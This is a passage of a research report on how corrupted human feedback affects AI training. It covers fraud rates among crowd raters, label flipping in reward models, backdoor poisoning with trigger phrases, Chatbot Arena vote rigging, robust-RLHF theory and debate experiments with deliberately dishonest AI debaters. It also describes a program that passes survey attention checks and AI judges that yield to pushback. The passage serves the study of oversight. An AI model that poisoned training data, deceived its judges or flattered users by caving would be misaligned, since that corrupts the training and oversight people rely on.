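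Identity checks look for several accounts sharing one internet address, or for people hiding their location. In a survey of 576 MTurk respondents in August 2018, Kennedy and colleagues flagged 96 for a foreign or disguised address. Their percentages imply that those 96 included 25 of the 39 respondents who failed at least one of five quality checks, and that the other 71 passed all five. Address checks also miss accounts that have been sold. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman found people buying and selling MTurk worker numbers on Facebook.

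An account's approval rating is weak evidence too. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (2026) points out that academic researchers are usually expected to pay everyone who finishes a study, so accounts that produce bad data can keep a high approval rating.

A company can also check raters without known answers by comparing them with one another. Vuurens and colleagues designed a filter that removes workers whose answers lie far from the consensus. In simulations it worked well until more than about half the workers were spammers. Beyond that point, spammers who kept repeating the same one or two labels often agreed with each other and pulled the consensus toward their answers. Such filters can also remove honest people with unusual opinions. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) warns that different definitions of "spammer" cover different groups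 of raters.

### Rates from 2008 to 2026

The earliest measurements in the table come from *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk* (Kittur, Chi and Suh, 2008), in which workers received five cents to rate a Wikipedia article and suggest improvements. *The micro-task market for lemons* (Ahler, Roush and Sood, 2021) reports three later surveys on MTurk. One of the 2026 figures comes from slides by CloudResearch, which recruits survey participants and builds fraud-detection tools. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on an audit of 13 providers by the recruitment company Prolific and academic co-authors. The 2024 figure on AI use comes from earlier work cited in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025).

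| Platform and year | Sample | What counted as faulty | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk, published 2008 | 210 ratings by 58 workers | Useless comment or implausibly short time | 58.6% of ratings | Kittur and colleagues |
| MTurk, 2011 | 33 workers | Voting patterns typical of spam | 39% of workers, plus 6% sloppy | Vuurens and colleagues |
| CrowdFlower, published 2015 | 1,000 workers | Failed at least one of two attention checks | 43.2% of workers | Gadiraju and colleagues |
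| MTurk, August 2018 | 576 respondents | Failed at least one of five quality checks | 6.8% of respondents | Kennedy and colleagues |
| The same survey | 576 respondents | Foreign or disguised internet address | 16.7% of respondents | Kennedy and colleagues |
| MTurk, 2018 to 2020 | Three surveys | Data of dubious quality | 25% to 35% of the data | Ahler and colleagues |
| Prolific, 2024 | One survey sample | Said they used AI on open-ended questions | 34.3% of respondents | Westwood |
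| Three unnamed platforms, 2026 | 1,095, 461 and 406 respondents | Problematic or fraudulent, by the company's own tests | 32.4%, 18.2% and 22.4% | CloudResearch |
| Twelve providers, 2026 | About 4,800 responses | Text probably not written by a human | Under 1% | Retraction Watch |
| MTurk, 2026 | 400 responses | Text probably not written by a human | About 16% | Retraction Watch |

These numbers do not form a trend, because almost every row measures something different. Even on one platform in roughly the same years, the rate was 6.8% by one definition and 25% to 35% by another. Study design also affects the rate. One MTurk study could use only 2.6% of its participants, and Cuskley and Sulik (2024) argue in *The burden for high-quality online data collection lies with researchers* that its methods explain much of this unusually low figure.

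Direct comparisons between platforms are more informative. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compared participants from five sources on the same kinds of test. Those from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks, follow instructions and read at a plausible speed than those from MTurk, Qualtrics or a pool of university students. The 2026 audit also found a large gap between MTurk and the other providers, and the preprint *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found high variance across seven platforms.

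The audit's low rate for the other twelve deserves some caution. Prolific paid for the audit and employs two of its authors. Prolific's detector correctly classified all 125 surveys that AI systems completed and all 124 that people completed, but the company ran those AI systems itself, and outsiders can't test the detector. The participants also had high approval ratings. The rate covers only automated text, so it doesn't count people who answer badly on their own.

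### Deliberate sabotage

None of the rates in the table measures how many raters want the result to be wrong. Gadiraju and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can learn a worker's intentions from the answers alone. Most of the behaviour they describe, such as pasting the same text into every box, has an obvious financial motive. Litman's research likewise traced much apparent bot activity to people abroad who wanted to earn money from surveys and often spoke little English. Wessling, Huber and Netzer found that many MTurk workers lie about who they are or what they own to get into paid studies, which doesn't necessarily mean they want to push the results in a particular direction.

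The closest thing to direct evidence on malicious raters is a recruitment experiment. In *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015) used one task to hire crowd workers to attack another, and roughly one third were willing. This suggests that an attacker with money could find accomplices. It doesn't show how many raters already work for an attacker, or how many would help if they fully understood the harm.

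Ordinary quality checks also miss saboteurs, who can pass every test and lie only on the few comparisons that matter. Even if few raters fail the checks, any share of those who pass could be saboteurs. Nobody has yet measured the rate of sabotage.

### Raters who ask a language model

Crowd workers can now use language models to avoid the work without producing obvious rubbish. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had MTurk workers summarise research abstracts and estimated, from keystrokes and a text classifier, that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. A 2026 review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, still puts reported use at close to one third in text-heavy crowd work.

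Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, distinguish people who get help with an answer from those who hand over the whole task. In a pilot study, they found that 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. They call this figure illustrative, and it probably overstates the problem, since people may also paste their own words. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a tool that looks for AI help in keystroke records and reports its use in three Prolific studies with 928 participants in 2025.

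Raters who hand the whole task to an AI program get past most of the older checks. Westwood built a program that reads a survey page, generates answers to fit an assigned age, income and education, and keeps track of its earlier answers. It also imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. When a question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

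Westwood showed only that such a program can pass, and says that no precise measure exists of how many are in use. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that finishing one survey is much easier than keeping an account going on a platform that tracks devices and behaviour over time. They also dispute later claims of substantial contamination, partly because the studies behind those claims didn't publish enough of their methods. The group includes a Prolific employee and a former adviser to the company, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Still, the distinction between ability and actual use is sound, and the 2026 audit supports it. The responses it flagged were mostly incoherent, as expected from old-fashioned scripts, while the AI chatbots the researchers tested did better than humans on nearly every measure.

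The main danger for a pool of raters is that good answers may all come from one source. Suppose nine raters each judge which of two responses is correct. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. If all nine instead copy the same model, which is right 80% of the time, each rater improves by ten percentage points, but the majority is right only 80% of the time because all nine votes are identical.

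The raters would score higher on gold questions, and their agreement would rise to 100%, which people usually take as a sign of quality. In practice their answers would differ somewhat, because people word their questions differently and a model can vary its answers, but they would still share the model's misconceptions.

A model can sometimes decide a panel's majority even if only a minority of raters copy it. If each of nine raters has a 34.3% chance of copying the same model, at least five do so on 16% of panels. The 34.3% figure comes from open-ended survey questions, and people may have less reason to consult a model before clicking on one of two responses. The temptation is presumably greater when the responses are long and technical.

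### What the rates mean for the thresholds

Several rates in the table exceed one third, and one exceeds one half. Raters usually report to one company that counts their answers, so the limit for a trusted collector applies. In a large pool whose honest raters are right 75% of the time, that limit is just under one third of raters always choosing the wrong answer.

Spammers who click at random do much less damage. In a two-way choice they are right half the time and mostly cancel one another out. If a share s of raters click at random and the rest are right with probability p, the chance that any one label is right is

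0.5 + (1 − s)(p − 0.5)

When a share s of raters click at random, the raters' average accuracy stays above one half as long as the rest do better than chance. A large enough panel therefore still reaches the right answer, but the number of labels it needs grows roughly as 1/(1 − s)². If 39% of raters click at random, the share of spammers that Vuurens and colleagues found, the panel needs about 2.7 times as many labels as it would with no random clickers.

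For a panel of nine drawn at random from a pool whose honest members are right 75% of the time, the majority is right

- 95% of the time with no faulty raters;
- 83% of the time if 39% of raters click at random;
- 40% of the time if 39% of raters always choose the wrong answer.

Raters who always click on the left-hand response cast random votes if the software shuffles the order of responses separately for each rater. If everyone sees the same order, these raters vote as a bloc without having planned it.

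### Averages and clusters

Faulty raters are concentrated on particular platforms, in particular tasks and at particular times, but all these calculations treat them as evenly spread. Pooling all 5,200 responses in the 2026 audit would give a rate of about 2%, far below the 16% on MTurk. Kennedy and colleagues reviewed their own MTurk surveys since 2013 and found foreign or disguised addresses for about 20% of respondents in the summer and autumn of 2018, after much lower rates in some earlier periods.

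Changing the task can make a larger difference. In their second experiment, Kittur and colleagues asked workers to count an article's references, images and sections and to supply keywords before rating it. Meaningless or copied comments fell from 48.6% to 2.5%, because faking the work took nearly as much effort as doing it. Higher pay doesn't necessarily help. Eickhoff (2011) cites an image-labelling study in which very high rewards attracted more inefficient and malicious workers.

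Clusters of faulty raters matter because each panel votes separately. Suppose 20% of a company's raters always choose the wrong answer and the rest are always right. If raters are assigned to panels at random, wrong answers win on 2% of nine-person panels. If instead half the panels come from a platform where 5% of raters are faulty and half from one where 35% are, the average is still 20%, but wrong answers win on 8.6% of panels, almost all of them on the second platform.

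### When a tenth of the workers supply two fifths of the labels

Rates per worker can also differ greatly from rates per label. In the first experiment by Kittur and colleagues, eight of the 58 workers (14%) supplied 90 of the 123 suspect ratings. Those 90 made up 43% of all the ratings collected. Spammers have a good reason to submit many labels, since they earn more per hour when they spend less time on each one.

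Suppose 100 raters produce 15,000 preference labels, three for each of 5,000 comparisons. Ten prolific raters supply 600 labels each, or 40% of the total, and the other 90 supply 100 each. Ten of the 100 raters are faulty, and the rest are always right. The table shows how often the majority of a comparison's three labels is wrong, assuming the software assigns comparisons at random.

| Who the ten faulty raters are | Share of labels from faulty raters | Wrong majorities if they always choose the worse response | Wrong majorities if they click at random |
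|---|---|---|---|
| Ten occasional raters | 6.7% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| One prolific and nine occasional raters | 10% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All ten prolific raters | 40% | 35% | 10% |

An audit that counts workers would give a rate of 10% in every row. To find out which row applies, the company has to sample labels or weight each worker by the number of labels they supplied.

It could also limit each rater to 150 labels. If all 100 raters reached the limit, the ten faulty ones would supply 10% of the labels, whoever they were. The limit works only if each account belongs to a different person, and a spammer who has reached it has a reason to buy another account.

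## Experiments with corrupted labels in preference learning and reward modelling

When a panel votes on which of two responses is better, a bad label can affect only that comparison. AI companies, however, usually pool their preference labels to train a reward model, which gives a numerical score to any response, including answers to questions no rater saw. The company then uses the scores to train another model or to pick the best of its outputs, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A bad label can therefore influence the answers to many other questions.

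### How labels become scores

The standard method uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that raters prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' labels as probable as possible. Each label for A pulls the gap wider and each label for B pulls it narrower, and less expected labels pull harder. At a gap of 1, each label for B pulls with a strength of 0.73 and each label for A with a strength of 0.27, so the pulls balance if 73% of the labels favour A.

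Corrupt raters distort the scores by giving false labels. Flipping a random 10% of the labels would lower the share favouring A to 68% and the fitted gap from 1 to 0.78. The gap would be 0.37 with 30% flipped and zero with 50%. Given enough labels, randomly flipping fewer than 50% of them shrinks the gap without reversing it.

Other patterns of corruption do more harm. A rater's mistakes may fall mainly on close calls, where the two responses are almost equally good. An attacker may corrupt only labels for prompts that contain a trigger, such as a certain phrase, so that the trained model misbehaves on those prompts and looks normal otherwise. A strategic rater exaggerates a real opinion to pull the model further toward it.

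### Annotators who missed a swapped choice

Labels can also be wrong without malice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, borrowed a test for choice blindness from psychology. The experimenter asks people to choose between two things, secretly swaps their choice, and checks whether they object. In the original study, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

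Wu had 50 people on Prolific each compare 20 pairs of AI responses. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen response and asked for a justification, but four times per person it showed the rejected response instead. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. One person chose an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although its facts were wrong. In 34.5% of the swaps, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests they remembered something of it.

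The experiment shows that raters are a poor safeguard against errors that happen after the click. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used data set. People found the bug only months after release, by inspecting the data by hand, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. The experiment doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because ordinary software records the rater's first click. Wu's page also showed only one response, while professional platforms often keep both in view.

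AI judges have a different weakness. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some relied on rereading their own reasoning to reject the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when the conversation contained only its choice. In another test, Wu told the models that the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider. Across the thirteen models with valid results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%.

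### Half the signal gone, with accuracy almost unchanged

Wu then flipped a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF, a data set published by Anthropic, and trained reward models on about 160,000 of its labelled pairs. The main measure was the average margin by which a model scored the preferred response above the rejected one on unaltered test pairs. The margin halved at 16.3% flipped labels for DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and at 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). By the formula above, a gap of 1 halves at about 23.5%.

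Accuracy is the share of test pairs that a model ranks as the raters did. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

| Labels flipped at random | Drop in accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently than by the model with unaltered labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

A company that checks only accuracy would probably miss 10% corruption, because the changes in ranking nearly cancel. About 6.1% of pairs go from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Comparing a suspect model with one known to be clean works better. In Wu's tests, this detected 10% corruption 64% of the time and 20% corruption every time, but companies rarely have a clean model.

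A smaller margin is not harmful in itself, because the reward model would still pick the same responses if every gap shrank by half. Wu therefore also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored their choices with the model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as corruption rose. At 50% it disappeared, as expected, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. But even then, the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a company relying on those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement. That model had largely learned to favour longer responses.

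These percentages come on top of errors already in the data, which Wu puts at 10% to 15%. If 12.5% of the labels were already wrong, the two halfway points correspond to about 25% and 37% wrong labels in total. If 39% of raters clicked at random, which is among the higher rates measured on MTurk, they would add 19.5% flipped labels. That would be enough to halve the smaller model's margin but not the larger one's. Reward models in commercial use typically have at least 7 billion parameters and may tolerate more flipped labels.

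Which labels are flipped matters more than these averages suggest. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost vanished, and the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently. Flipping the 30% with the largest margins changed only 23%. Wu attributes this to reward models learning mostly from close calls. The formula supports this for correct labels, which pull with a strength of 0.48 at a gap of 0.1 and only 0.05 at a gap of 3. However, a flipped label at a gap of 3 pulls with a strength of 0.95, so the formula alone doesn't explain why flipping easy pairs did so little damage. If the result holds on other data, honest raters' mistakes would be especially harmful, because they make most of them on close calls.

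### Triggers need far fewer bad labels

An attacker who wants a model to misbehave only when triggered doesn't need to degrade its general quality. According to *GREAT* (2025), early attacks on preference data, including one by Rando and Tramèr (2023), worked with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. *SAFER* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a hidden behaviour, and other work in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that tests with PoisonBench, a benchmark for such attacks, showed a log-linear relation between the poisoned share and the effect.

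In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents made the model produce gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger, while 100 documents did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. They found that success in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training, also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share.

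Later training sometimes removes a planted behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 0.5% of one set of fine-tuning examples planted a trigger, but it stopped working after clean preference training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the behaviour was rare until fine-tuning and then persisted. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the share of cases in which at least one of 32 attack attempts succeeded was 0.2% after pretraining, 22.5% after fine-tuning, 24.2% after preference training and 20.0% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. These figures come from a single training run.

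Corrupting preference labels may also be less effective than corrupting other training data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs for two models. Both learned to favour the attacker's response on nearly all the poisoned pairs (98.7% and 99.6%), but the poisoning had a limited effect on what they wrote. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a 2025 theoretical analysis that found that an attacker who can only add preference data may need to add a lot.

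### Why a fixed number is worse than a fixed share

A larger data set protects the company if an attack requires corrupting a fixed share of the data, because the attacker then has to corrupt more labels. If a fixed number of corrupted labels is enough, more data gives no protection, and recruiting more raters increases the risk.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether an attack on preference labels would also need 250 bad labels, but suppose it did and each rater supplied 150. Two malicious raters would then be enough, whether the pool had 100 raters or 10,000. If one rater in 1,000 is malicious, a pool of 100 contains at least two of them about 0.5% of the time, and a pool of 10,000 almost always does. The company would therefore need at least N − 1 of its N raters to be honest, not just a majority, and this becomes harder to meet as the pool grows.

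Asking several raters about each comparison would restore the protection of a majority. According to Wu, the usual approach treats one label per comparison as enough. If the 10,000 raters worked in random panels of three, about three panels in a million would include two malicious raters. Their 1.5 million labels would cover 500,000 comparisons, and the malicious raters would control the outcome of only one or two. This method requires three labels per comparison, and it fails if the malicious raters can arrange to be on the same panels.

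### Rigging a public leaderboard

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare responses from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking, and a high rank is valuable publicity for an AI company. Nobody vets the voters, so dishonest ones can act as corrupt raters.

The obvious way to cheat is to wait for one's own model to appear and vote for it. With more than 190 models on the site, each model appears in only about 1% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated that moving up one place this way takes more than 10,000 votes for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one, counting the comparisons in which the model doesn't appear.

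*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient way to raise a model's rank. Chatbot Arena fits all models' scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank, for example by lowering a close rival's score. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, a cheat who used every comparison, including those without the target, could raise a model's rank with hundreds of votes, and even 900 votes would be about 0.05% of the total. In one demonstration, a model rose 15 places over about 27,000 new votes, compared with one place under normal voting.

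The attacker has to recognise the anonymous models from their responses, and limits on votes per internet address make the attack harder. Min and colleagues did not test the attack on the live site. So few votes can change the ranking partly because neighbouring models are often nearly tied. The same votes would barely change a reward model's average accuracy.

### Guarantees that weaken with the corrupted share

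Experiments can test only the attacks their designers think of. Theorists instead assume an attacker can inspect all the comparisons and change up to a share ε of them in any way, and then prove a limit on the damage. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues prove such limits in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2026, first circulated in 2024) for a method that resembles a trimmed mean. The method fits a reward model, drops the share ε of labels that are least probable under the model, refits the model to the rest, and repeats this until the fit stops improving.

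The limit depends on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons span the features that matter to raters. With good coverage in every direction, the limit grows almost in proportion to ε. Under two weaker conditions, it grows as √ε or as the fourth root of ε. Reducing corruption from 4% to 1% therefore cuts the limit to about a quarter of its original size in the first case, half in the second and 71% in the third. The theorems don't give a tolerable percentage of corrupted labels, because they contain unspecified constants and factors that grow with the length of the task. They also require scores to be a linear function of known features and the company to estimate ε in advance.

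Dropping improbable labels works best on flips of easy pairs. At a gap of 3, a flipped label has a probability of 5% and stands out. At a gap of 0.1, its probability is 48%, so it looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. Flips of this kind did the most damage in Wu's experiment. The theorems still cover this case because they bound the total damage, including damage from corrupt labels that the method keeps.

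Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend the results to several agents that each have their own preferences, with ε below one half. They measure the loss as how much agents could gain by abandoning the recommended behaviour. This loss again grows almost in proportion to ε with good coverage and as √ε with weaker coverage, and it increases with the number of agents. The first two methods take too much computation to run in practice, so Nika and colleagues add a faster one that computes a weaker kind of equilibrium.

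*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate correction for each label to the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the gap is 1, a correction of −3 turns it into −2, so the rater picks the better response only 12% of the time. The method estimates the scores and corrections together, with a penalty that keeps most corrections at zero. It recovers the true scores as the dataset grows if the number of corrupt labels grows more slowly than the total. This condition allows a fixed 250 bad labels but not a constant 10% of bad raters.

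That is consistent with the results on triggers, where a fixed number of bad examples was enough, because the theorem concerns the average error over all the comparisons in the data. If only 250 comparisons in a million contain the trigger, the scores can be badly wrong on every one of them while the average error stays close to zero.

### One rater who exaggerates

A strategic rater wants the trained model to suit their own taste. A label is only a choice between A and B, so they exaggerate by labelling as someone with different or stronger opinions would. For example, a rater who would honestly choose accurate responses 73% of the time might choose them 95% of the time.

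*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that amounts to the following. One rater cares only about accuracy and another only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on each, and response B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A's total value is 1 and B's is 0.75, so a method that maximises the total picks A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the method picks B, which the first rater actually prefers.

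Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic rater can make the result of Pessimistic Social Welfare, a published method, almost arbitrarily bad. Suppose eight of nine raters each have a mild preference for the same quality, at an eighth of the maximum strength the method allows. The ninth claims a full-strength preference for another quality that nobody cares about. This claim can outweigh the other eight preferences and make the method choose a response that is almost worthless to everyone. The proof covers only this method, so it doesn't show that every method in commercial use fails as badly.

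A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total value, where k is the number of raters, or about 11% with nine raters. The proof builds on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule that can choose among three or more options must let one fixed voter decide. That voter's favourite response may be worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the other eight, while another response is worth almost 1 to all nine.

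They avoid this result by assuming that the model can adjust each quality independently, for instance by making answers warmer without making them less accurate. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each quality. It then chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case result, given the remaining uncertainty. A rater who already wants more warmth than the median gains nothing by demanding still more. The method is only approximately strategyproof because the estimates are imprecise, but collecting four times as many labels from each rater halves the limit on how much a rater can gain by lying.

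The remedy needs a lot of data. One part of its possible loss shrinks as 1/√k, where k is the number of raters, because the median comes closer to the mean with more raters. Another part grows as k/√n, where n is the number of labels per rater. Going from 9 to 36 raters halves the first part but quadruples the second if n stays the same. Keeping the second part constant would take 16 times as many labels per rater, or 64 times as many in total. The guarantee also assumes that raters pursue their own interests individually, so it doesn't cover a group that coordinates or a saboteur who just wants the model to be bad.

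*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies simpler strategyproof rules, leaving aside the problem of estimating preferences from noisy labels. One rule takes a vote on each decision the model will face and counts only which option each person prefers, so exaggerating has no effect. Another picks a person at random and follows their preferences. Both discard information about how strongly people feel, which a company needs to maximise total value.

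### How much corruption each result allows

The measured amounts in the table apply only to the models and attacks that researchers tested, so a cleverer attack might need less.

| Type of corruption | Amount | Effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 16.3% or 32.6% of labels, depending on the model | Halves the average margin | Measured |
| Random flips | Anything below 50% | Shrinks score gaps but keeps their order, given unlimited labels | Proved, if the Bradley–Terry formula holds |
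| Flips of close calls | 30% of labels | Nearly destroys the signal | Measured |
| Poisoned preference data | 0.3% to 5% in successful attacks, though 10% had a limited effect in one test | Plants a hidden behaviour or biases the model | Measured |
| Poisoned pretraining documents | 250 documents, at every model size tested | Gibberish when the trigger appears | Measured |
| Rigged leaderboard votes | Hundreds among 1.7 million | Raises a model's rank | Measured in simulation |
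| Any change to a share ε of comparisons | No specific percentage | Loss limited by a multiple of ε, √ε or the fourth root of ε | Proved for linear scores |
| Strategic exaggeration | One rater | Almost arbitrarily bad result | Proved for one method |
| Strategic exaggeration with the median remedy | Any number of raters, each acting alone | Gain from lying shrinks as each rater supplies more labels | Proved for linear scores and independently adjustable qualities |

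## Experiments with planted dishonest AI debaters and agents

In these experiments, researchers tell a person or an AI model to argue for a wrong answer, then measure how often the final decision is right. Because they plant the dishonest advisors themselves, they know how many there are, which nobody knows for ordinary raters. Some of the experiments are debates in front of a judge, and others are panels of AI agents that try to agree on an answer.

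### Debates about stories the judge has not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate mainly with people, because AI models were still poor debaters. Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debating team. Each question was about a science-fiction story that the debaters could read but the judge could not. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software verified as genuine, and the judge decided when to end the debate. In the control sessions, the judge heard from a single advisor, called a consultant, who argued for the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half.

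Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debating model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model then picked the most persuasive one. Without help, human judges were right 60% of the time and AI judges were right 48% of the time.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Right after a debate | Right after a consultancy |
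|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% |

The first row uses data from 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and the difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The consultancies began months after the debates, with a partly different set of participants.

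Debate between GPT-4 debaters didn't help judges in 2023, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving them. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges did worse when GPT-4 argued for the right answer, perhaps because they kept suspecting a lie they hadn't caught yet. GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much of the story as human debaters and often repeated itself.

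More skilful advisors seem to make debate better and consultancy worse. When people replaced GPT-4 as the advisors, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when they made their AI models more persuasive. A more persuasive consultant misleads the judge more often, but in debates, extra persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than it helped the opponent. If this trend holds for much stronger models, it is the best experimental argument for debate.

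The human judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues ignored verdicts in which a judge was less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. This reduced the share of all questions with a wrong verdict from 12% to about 4%, but left 35% without an answer.

### When the judge has the same information

A judge who can't read the story depends entirely on the debaters for evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tried questions in mathematics, logic, science and other fields, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four AI models judged them.

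Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. The more important comparison is with a judge that answers the question alone, and those results were mixed. On text questions with no hidden article, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, both did better without debate. More rounds of debate made no significant difference.

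*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites these three studies for the finding that judges are less accurate with a consultant who is wrong half the time than with two debaters. It also observes that people who use AI models today are often in the same position as the consultant's judge, since they have to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

The consultant in these experiments is much less reliable than a real AI model, though, because it argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. When their debating model could choose its own answer, it picked the right one on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task.

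### One side always argues for the truth

The design of these experiments guarantees that one debater argues for the right answer, so none of them tests whether a debater will be honest. The accuracy figures measure how often the judge believes the right answer when someone argues for it. With AI debaters, human judges were wrong 12% of the time and AI judges 24% of the time, even though the 1-of-2 condition held in every debate.

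Michael and colleagues examined the wrong verdicts in the human debates. In 46% of these verdicts, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument, with some verdicts involving both. In consultancies, the most common cause of wrong verdicts was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it.

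Strictly speaking, neither debater was honest, because each argued for the side the experimenters had assigned, whatever they believed. In at least one debate, the person defending the right answer lied because it seemed the best way to win. The set-up is closer to the economists' model of advisors with opposed interests, who can withhold evidence but can't forge it. The certified quotations served as that evidence. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

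Kenton and colleagues also asked what happens if a debater chooses its own side. They reused their existing debates and treated a debater as having chosen its side if it was defending the answer the model gives when asked directly. They did the same with the consultants. Judges believed these consultants about equally often whether they were right or wrong. In debates, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected some of the right ones.

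A judge can catch more of a model's errors and still be less accurate overall. If the model chooses correctly on 88% of questions, as it did on the reading tasks, a judge who always accepts its answer is also right 88% of the time. A judge who accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects half of its wrong ones is right only 85% of the time, but lets through half as many errors. On the reading tasks, judges were less accurate overall with debate than with a consultant that chose its own side. The debate judge may still be better for training, because a judge who always accepts the model's answer rewards it for every mistake.

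Even here, the opponent automatically took the other side. If both debaters had been free to choose, two copies of one model would usually have agreed. On questions the model gets wrong, often neither would have argued for the right answer. Kenton and colleagues leave debates with two free choices to future work, so none of the three studies tests the assumption that someone will defend the right answer.

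### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

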